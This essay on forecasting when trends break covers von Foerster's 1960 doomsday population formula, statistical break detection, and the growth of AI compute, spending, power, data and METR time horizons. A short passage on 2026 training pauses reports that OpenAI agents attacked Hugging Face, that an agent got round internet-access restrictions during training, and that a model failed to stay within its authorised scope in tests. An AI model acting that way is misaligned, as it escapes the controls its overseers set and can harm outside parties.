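Engineers who measured leakage had some warning that clock speeds would stop rising. A forecaster with no such measurement has to use the trend's own figures to recognise a break, and this can take decades. In one well-known case, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a formula for the world's population in *Science* in November 1960. Population growth stopped speeding up within a few years, yet the population stayed above the formula's curve until about 1993.

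### A curve that reaches infinity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot began with the logistic equation, in which crowding slows growth. They accepted that it suits fruit flies in milk bottles, but argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together. A larger population would get better at overcoming hazards and feeding itself, and so would grow faster still. They therefore made the growth rate rise with the population, *N*:

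growth rate = *a* × *N*<sup>1/*k*</sup>

Solving this gives the population at time *t*:

*N* = *C* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *k* is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, and each doubling takes half of the time left before *t*₀. A population that doubles in 500 years doubles again in the next 250, then in 125, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,000 years, at the end of which the formula gives an infinite population. This is hyperbolic growth, the pattern that ship sizes seemed to follow before the *Great Eastern*.

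Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got 179 billion for *C*, 0.99 for *k* and 2026.87 for *t*₀, which falls in mid-November 2026. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. They claimed that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict that date to within 30 years, and that their own forecast extended the record by only 4%. But years are a poor measure of distance on this curve, because it doubles almost five times between the year 0 and 1958 and more than three times again by 2020. Measured in doublings, the forecast to 2020 was about two thirds as long as the record.

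The fit could not single out a day, because *t*₀ had a margin of error of 5.5 years. Von Foerster and his co-authors chose Friday 13 November, which was his birthday, as International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to show that any population whose growth keeps accelerating will run into trouble. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control that would keep the population steady, with families of just over two children.

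It is harder to say how much of it was a joke. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, which draws on von Foerster's archive, describes him as a trained magician who defended the article in print without ever breaking character. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter about it, then had to revise the reply when he learned that the letter was a joke. The article's subtitle also makes the prediction conditional: the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years.

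### Ahead of schedule in 1987

In *Papers on World Population*, Stuart Umpleby lists two later checks in *Science*. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby wrote in 1987 that the population was "still ahead of schedule". The table, which uses the middle of each year, shows why the formula still looked good to both.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
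|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 1994 | 5.73 | 5.6 | 2% below |
| 1997 | 6.30 | 5.8 | 8% below |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.1 | 13% below |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 89% below |

*How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) gives the figure for 1990, *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) gives the figure for 1994, and *End of the Population Explosion?* (Discover, 1997) gives the figure for 1997.

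The yearly growth rate had peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to International Business Times UK. The formula required only about 1.6% that year, so the population was growing faster than the curve. The formula's rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by 1.7% a year and the curve by 2.2%. But the population was 12% above the curve by 1975, and the curve didn't catch up until about 1993. Anyone who compared only the totals therefore saw about eighteen years late that growth had become too slow for the formula, and thirty years late that it had peaked.

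The growth rate showed the break earlier, but not clearly. Part of the 1963 peak was a rebound in China after the famine of 1959 to 1961, so someone who saw growth slow a few years later could reasonably have thought it was returning to normal. Most countries also hold a census only about once every ten years. And falling birth rates took a long time to affect the total population because, as Moffett explains, poorer countries had so many young people that their populations kept growing.

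Plotting 1 ÷ *N* against time would have helped. When *k* is 1, 1 ÷ *N* falls by the same amount every year, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that reaches zero on doomsday. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates a population of two billion to 1927, four billion to 1974, five billion to 1987 and eight billion to 2022. With *N* in billions, 1 ÷ *N* fell by 0.0053 a year from 1927 to 1974, by 0.0038 a year from 1974 to 1987, and by 0.0021 a year from 1987 to 2022. The line's slope had already fallen by more than a quarter by the time Umpleby found that world population was ahead of the forecast.

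In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) examined the same kind of chart with data up to 2023. He found that the population began to grow hyperbolically around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030, and left that curve in the twenty-first century. Under his new formula, the population peaks in 2030 instead. That seems too early, because the population has grown by about 0.9% a year since 2022, and the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

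### Why the feedback failed

Von Foerster's feedback worked only if every improvement in living conditions made the population grow faster. For a long time this happened, mainly because more children survived. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boom came from falling death rates among the young rather than from larger families. But this source of growth is limited. If 40 of every 100 children die and medicine then saves them all, the number of survivors rises by two thirds, and saving children can't raise it any further.

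Once most children survived, parents had fewer of them. Contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid jobs, and families moved to cities, where children cost money instead of helping on the farm. The world's birth rate is now less than half its level in 1960. People kept inventing things, but they no longer had more children as they grew richer.

Spears says that population specialists at the time knew this, and letters to *Science* called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that nobody knew in 1960 how close the peak in growth was. Both can be right. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it passes 5% in 2007. Few countries have ever had more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, which would give growth of 5% if nobody died. A critic in 1960 could have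 shown from this that the formula would fail by about 2007 at the latest, but not that it would start to fail within a few years. Even now, the demographer Peter McDonald considers fertility hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

The world had about 8.3 billion people in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the predicted day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where they debated whether warnings of catastrophe can help prevent it. This forecast probably did little to prevent the outcome it predicted. Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen even without China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations, which were far more forceful than a journal article.

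### How much data a change of slope needs

The chicken could tell that its trend had ended on the first morning without food, because until then its breakfast had never varied. Most data scatter around their trend, so a forecaster has to wait until they can distinguish a change in the slope from the usual scatter.

Suppose a quantity doubles twice a year and then slows to one doubling a year. A new reading arrives every quarter, and on a logarithmic scale each one is typically half a doubling above or below the line, independently of the others. The forecaster fits a line to the *n* readings since the break. The standard error of its slope, which is the typical error that the scatter causes, is about

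*s* × √12 ÷ *n*<sup>1.5</sup>

per quarter, where *s* is the scatter. Waiting helps in two ways. More readings average out the scatter, which accounts for a factor of *n*<sup>0.5</sup>, and a longer line is harder to tilt, which accounts for a factor of *n*.

| Quarters since the break | Standard error (doublings a year) | Size of the slowdown in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
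| 6 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 6.0 |

By the usual standard of two standard errors, the slowdown starts to show after about six quarters. The forecaster then has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it, because the scatter is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. After eight quarters her chance is about 90%. These figures assume that she knows the old rate exactly and when the break happened. If she also knew the exact level of the old line, she could measure how far each new reading falls below it and detect the slowdown about two quarters sooner. Monthly data would cut the wait from six quarters to about four, but only if the errors in neighbouring months are unrelated.

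A break takes much longer to detect when shocks accumulate. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a bad year shifts the whole future path, so a forecaster can learn the rate only by averaging the period-to-period changes. The standard error of that average is the size of a typical shock divided by √*n*. With shocks of half a doubling per quarter, a slowdown from two doublings a year to one takes 16 quarters to reach two standard errors. A milder slowdown, to 1.5 doublings a year, takes about 9 quarters with independent scatter and 64 with accumulating shocks.

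Solar module prices fell by 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. If the fall had stopped completely, the change would have taken nine years to reach two standard errors, or about twelve after allowing for uncertainty about the old rate, which was estimated from 33 yearly changes. Two or three years of flat prices are therefore weak evidence about whether such a trend is over. The price of polysilicon or the number of factories under construction might be better evidence.

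### Searching for the date of a break

If a forecaster has a date in mind beforehand, such as the day a new law took effect, she can use a simple test for a break. She fits one line to the whole record and separate lines to the periods before and after that date, then checks whether the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would explain.

Usually, though, people choose the date by looking at the chart. Someone who tries twenty unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "break" in a record that has none. Tests of neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Statisticians correct for the search by requiring stronger evidence. For a single change in an average growth rate, at an unknown date in the middle 70% of the record, they usually raise the threshold from about two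 standard errors to about three.

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for records that may contain several breaks. It works as follows.

1. Set a minimum length for each stretch between breaks, often 15% of the record.
2. Find the date that leaves the smallest squared errors if there is one break, then the best pair of dates if there are two, and so on.
3. Keep an extra break only if it reduces the errors by more than a similar search would in data without that break.
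4. Calculate a range of plausible dates for each break.

If the method requires at least 15% of the record on each side of a break, it can't place one in the last eighteen months of a ten-year record, which is often the period in dispute. Repeating the test every quarter doesn't solve this, because each repetition adds to the chance of a false alarm unless the forecaster raises the threshold again.

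The result also depends on the kind of trend the forecaster fits. On a logarithmic scale, world population from 1700 to 1960 curves upward, so a search for straight stretches would probably find several breaks. On a chart of 1 ÷ population, the same record is much closer to one straight line.

### How much of the past should count?

Discarding the data from before a suspected break can make a forecast worse, even if the trend did break. Suppose a cost fell by 10% a year for twenty years, then by 5% a year for the last five, with random yearly shocks of 15% that accumulate. If the forecaster averages only the last five changes, her estimate of the current rate is typically wrong by 6.7 percentage points. If she averages all 25, the older data bias her estimate by 4 points, but the typical error from the shocks falls to 3. The combined error is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, which is smaller than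 the error from using the last five changes alone.

If the cost had stopped falling altogether, using the long record would bias her estimate by 8 points, for a combined error of 8.5, and she would do better to use only the last five years. So the best window is longer when the trend is more erratic and the break is smaller. Forecasters who can't tell how erratic the trend is or how large the break was often average the forecasts from several windows.

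Von Foerster's data covered two thousand years. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the formula agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mistake was to turn a temporary demographic change into a timeless law. The long record produced a narrow margin of error of 5.5 years, but that margin covered only the scatter of the estimates around the curve. It did not allow for changes in people's behavior, and twenty centuries of large families could not show what people would do with reliable contraception.

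### An upward break in AI progress

The same methods can show that a trend has sped up. The research group Epoch AI dates such a break to April 2024 in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score per model.

No single test can cover a long period, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. Epoch therefore assumes that each model has a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and that the model's expected score on the test is

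1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*b*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *b* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one to compare the difficulty of the two. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

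Epoch looked for a break by fitting two connected straight lines to the highest scores over time, with the lines meeting at the date that gave the best fit. In data up to December 2025, that date was April 2024. The top score rose by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The new trend was about twenty months old by the end of the data.

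Only a few models ever held the record, so the estimated date of the break could easily be wrong by several months. That matters for explaining the break, because OpenAI released its first model trained to reason in steps, an obvious candidate for the cause, in September 2024. The figure of 90% also depends on the index's scale, which has no natural unit. A different way of combining the tests could spread the later scores further apart relative to the earlier ones. But METR's time horizons, which use different tasks, also began doubling faster around 2024, so the speed-up is probably not just a product of Epoch's scale.

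Later scores are a better check than the fit, because Epoch couldn't have chosen the break date to suit them. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for that date at the faster rate and about 159 at the old rate. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimated that scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

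## What keeps the inputs to AI growing, and what could stop them?

AI companies have improved their models largely by using more computation to train them, but the best-known trend in training computation did not last. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", estimated that the number of arithmetic operations used to train well-known systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. The number doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year.

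OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit this growth eventually, but thought it could last several more years. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI considered absolute limits far away. But at one doubling every 3.4 months, the hardware cost of a training run would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in five years, unless hardware got cheaper.

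### Where the 2018 trend would have led

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimates what a training run on the trend line would cost at the cloud prices of the time. The cost would be over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would exceed the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would exceed annual US GDP. About half a year later it would exceed the annual GDP of the world.

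Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the trend would pass US output only slightly later, in May 2027. Chips set a similar limit. By December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. Because the trend grew more than tenfold a year, even a large error in Lohn and Musser's estimate of a limit would only slightly change the date when the trend reached it.

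They suspected that the slowdown had already begun, because OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, used less than a fifth of the computation the trend predicted. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* puts the end earlier, at about the time OpenAI published the trend. The computation used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

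Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's series ended on an unusually large training run, AlphaGo Zero. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI. That is a billion times AlexNet's total and implies growth of about fivefold a year. AlphaGo Zero was roughly ninety times above a line with that slope starting at AlexNet. The line reaches AlphaGo Zero's level only in 2020, and the slower trend caught up because the largest runs grew little in the years after AlphaGo Zero.

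Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate of growth couldn't last, but they expected future progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation. Training computation grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Lohn and Musser also called traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but developers have since built clusters of over 100,000 chips.

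### How fast is training computation growing now?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Companies rarely publish the figures behind such estimates, and Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the trend has held, the largest training run by November 2026 used about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eight times as many as Grok 4, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this. If the trend broke in 2026, the available data on training runs could not yet show it on their own.

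The computation used to train AI models grows because developers spend more money and because each dollar buys more computation. Epoch estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

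### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Most of this pays for data centres and the chips in them. The table shows how much they would invest if that growth continued, compared with a US economy of about $32 trillion.

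| Year | Investment by the four companies | Share of the 2026 US economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 22% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 70% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 123% |

The two are equal after log(32,000 ÷ 725) ÷ log 1.77 = 6.6 years, or a little over seven if the economy grows by 5% a year. Growth of 77% a year therefore has to end by about 2033.

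This calculation gives only the latest date by which the present growth rate must end, so a slowdown in 2027 would fit it as well as one in 2032. A lower ceiling would make that date earlier. It would be 2029 if investors refused to put more than a tenth of the economy into AI, but nobody knows where they will stop. Lohn and Musser used the Apollo programme, at 2.2% of US output a year, as a benchmark for very large projects, and the four companies' plans already match it. Even after the present rate ends, the companies' investment could keep growing at 10% a year for decades.

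Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies a nearer limit, the world's supply of AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the working supply at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

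*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more confident that funding will last. It argues that spending plans support the present trend until at least 2028. AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the investment.

Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* is less sure. It reports leaked figures in which Anthropic, with revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it under contracts it can't cancel. Meanwhile, some business customers are switching to cheaper models. Such contracts would keep investment growing for a while after demand weakened, so someone who watched only investment would see the slowdown late.

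Spending on computation is still rising fast. Anthropic's has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's has grown threefold a year.

### Chips and training time

The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than training runs are. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate.

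Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a time because each uses only a small part of it. Epoch's *AI in 2030* estimates that a run uses about 2.5% of the supply while it is under way. If runs grow fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% after five years, in about 2030. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so growth in training runs would probably have to slow before then.

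*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that this will happen sooner. It argues that training computation will start growing three to four times more slowly at some point between 2027 and 2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch's figures make that plausible if spending stops growing. Computation would then grow only as fast as chips improve, by about 49% a year, and growth that takes six years at a fivefold annual rate would take 24 years.

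Inference, the work of answering users' requests, has a separate trend. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the number of long, multi-step tasks the world's AI chips could handle at once grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, and capacity grew faster because newer chips also have more and faster memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, Nvidia's latest chips have eight times the inference capacity of the previous generation, but the next generation will improve on them only about 2.2-fold. A forecaster who projected the past year's growth would be counting on another eightfold improvement. All these capacities are calculated, and in a test with one real model, the newest chips achieved about half the calculated figure.

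Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake them. If the trend continued, training times would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped growing and no other input grew faster to compensate, the annual growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that training times have already settled at around two months, so this source of growth may have ended early.

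A more distant limit is the time signals take to pass between chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the largest possible training run on existing kinds of equipment is between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> operations. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that range between late 2030 and early 2033.

### Electricity

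The same 2024 study concluded that electricity would probably limit training before chips did, but estimated that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be feasible by 2030. The power used by the largest runs has grown 2.1-fold a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if that growth continued. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. Their baseline estimate for all AI data centres in the United States was 5 gigawatts.

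*AI in 2030* says that companies may not be able to power training runs of more than a few gigawatts by 2030, but it describes ways around this limit. Developers can split a run between several sites, or build gas generators or solar panels with batteries beside a data centre instead of waiting for a grid connection. Local opposition could still slow them, since Big Technology reports that American politicians are campaigning against new data centres.

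Construction gives some warning of a slowdown, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. One due to open at the end of 2028 should be visibly under construction soon. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. The largest known site in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be a doubling time of about eleven months. Either the record is about to grow more slowly, or somebody is building a larger site that Epoch doesn't know about.

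### Data

Language models learn from text, which developers count in tokens, or pieces of words. The models' training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* estimates that humans have produced between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> tokens of public text. Developers could plausibly use it up before 2027.

Epoch doesn't expect this to stop training from growing. Images, audio and video might increase the supply of data tenfold, although at the past rate of growth that would last only 2.3 years. Models can also produce their own training data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Much of this would be useless for training, but computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, so developers can train models on the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human problems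 and answers into trillions of tokens of training material for its R1 model.

*Slowdown After 2028* disputes how much this can add, citing signs that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already had from human text. If so, generated data can't replace human text for long. Epoch also considers it uncertain how broad the benefits will be and how long they will last. The question would be easier to settle with evidence on whether training on checkable problems also improves a model at work nobody can check automatically.

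### Can past breakthroughs predict the next one?

New methods can replace an input that runs short or make better use of it. Some sceptics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that language models will never match general human intelligence and that AI needs a breakthrough to do so. Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that even if they are right, such AI may not be far off. The transformer is nine years old, so by the Lindy rule an equally important method has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and an even chance within nine. A breakthrough as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

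His arithmetic is correct, but he uses only the time since the last breakthrough. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, described earlier, can also account for previous breakthroughs. The table applies it to his list of discoveries.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Record | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer, counted from 2017 | 9 years, none | 25% | 36% |
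| As big as the transformer, counted from 1967 | 59 years, two | 14% | 22% |
| As big as the transformer, counted from 2010 | 16 years, one | 29% | 42% |
| Everything on the list, counted from 2010 | 16 years, three | 50% | 66% |

All four rows support Alexander's view that needing a breakthrough doesn't prove that decades remain. But they don't give a stable rate, since the chance of a breakthrough within three years ranges from 14% to 50% depending on what counts as one. The list also contains only methods that turned out to matter for today's language models. If AI needs one particular missing idea, a breakthrough as large as those on the list may not supply it, so the chance is lower than in the table.

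Alexander considers the objection that the easiest discoveries come first. He answers that the number of researchers grows too, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. Computer chips are a good precedent, because chipmakers kept doubling transistor density by employing ever more researchers. Needing more researchers also makes the rate of discovery depend on the same money as the other inputs. *AI in 2030* adds that developing new methods may take more and more computation, in which case a shortage of chips would slow both the growth of computation and the discovery of new methods.

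He also predicts that if language models stopped improving, developers would need only a few months of trying other ideas before progress resumed. OpenAI's record is a partial test of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the company's figures for how well its models predict unseen text after their first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. Progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training, especially training models to reason in steps. So a second method did take over, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until 18 months after GPT-4. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the scores look flat partly because of how they were measured, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

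### When companies decide to stop

In 2026 companies interrupted training that they had the money and chips to continue. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably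 stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

By late November OpenAI had published first-stage training results for a newer model, GPT-6.2, and for an unnamed successor. The results don't show when OpenAI trained these models or whether it has lifted the September pause. Other work clearly went on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's capabilities index by 11 November.

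Short pauses barely affect a fast trend. If computation doubles every 5.2 months, a two-week delay leaves it 6% below where it would have been, and a three-month delay leaves it a third below. Companies may catch up, because chips keep arriving during a pause. A lasting change in the growth rate would require an agreement or law that stays in force.

Some companies now want a shared limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first-stage results as a step towards "future pacing efforts", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that developers will agree on common limits. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a shared schedule to advance together, and a shared limit could similarly hold AI developers back. It would work only if each developer believed that the others were keeping to it. Government action is easier because 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has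 gone to one country, the United States. But President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI, and the accord that six technology companies signed with him that month is voluntary.

### When AI does the research

Growth could also outpace the trend if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

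An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less encouraging. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show much about the average, but they suggest that writing the code is easier for AI than deciding what the results mean.

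Even good automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, so Amdahl's law applies to them as it does to multicore chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, AI that does the rest ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant work could only double its speed. To go beyond that, AI would have to learn more from fewer experiments. If better AI stopped speeding up research, this feedback would weaken, much as von Foerster's population formula failed when greater prosperity no longer led to more children.

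A researcher at METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks a large part of the speed-up in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. That would let progress accelerate without more chips or power stations. If such gains grow while the supply of money and chips slows towards 2030, the trend in AI capabilities could stay straight even though its causes have changed.

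## Have AI capabilities followed their trend?

More money and chips affect most people only through what the resulting models can do. The best-known chart of this comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR published the chart in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over the next year it grew much faster, and by May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well.

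### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead.
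2. Each model attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff then check suspicious attempts for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).
4. When *t* equals *h*, this chance is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon.

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, a model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

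A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

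### Faster than the first trend

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. The table shows METR's later estimates.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
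|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

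The first five estimates date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

How fast the horizon has grown depends on which models and tasks one counts. METR (2026) gave doubling times for three periods when it announced the new tasks. The last column uses the doubling times from the new tasks to project Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon forward 346 days, to the release of Opus 4.6.

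| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Projection for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.4 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours |

Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 97 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the long-run rate, it would have been less than a third as long. A forecaster who trusted the original trend would have correctly expected growth to continue but badly underestimated its speed, much as forecasters underestimated how fast solar costs would fall.

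These two models alone can't prove that the trend broke upward. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval, growth at the long-run rate would have reached 6.0 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The models released in between make this explanation less likely, since they also lie above the old line. But nobody chose 2024 as a starting point before seeing the data, so the 89-day figure may partly reflect the search for a break.

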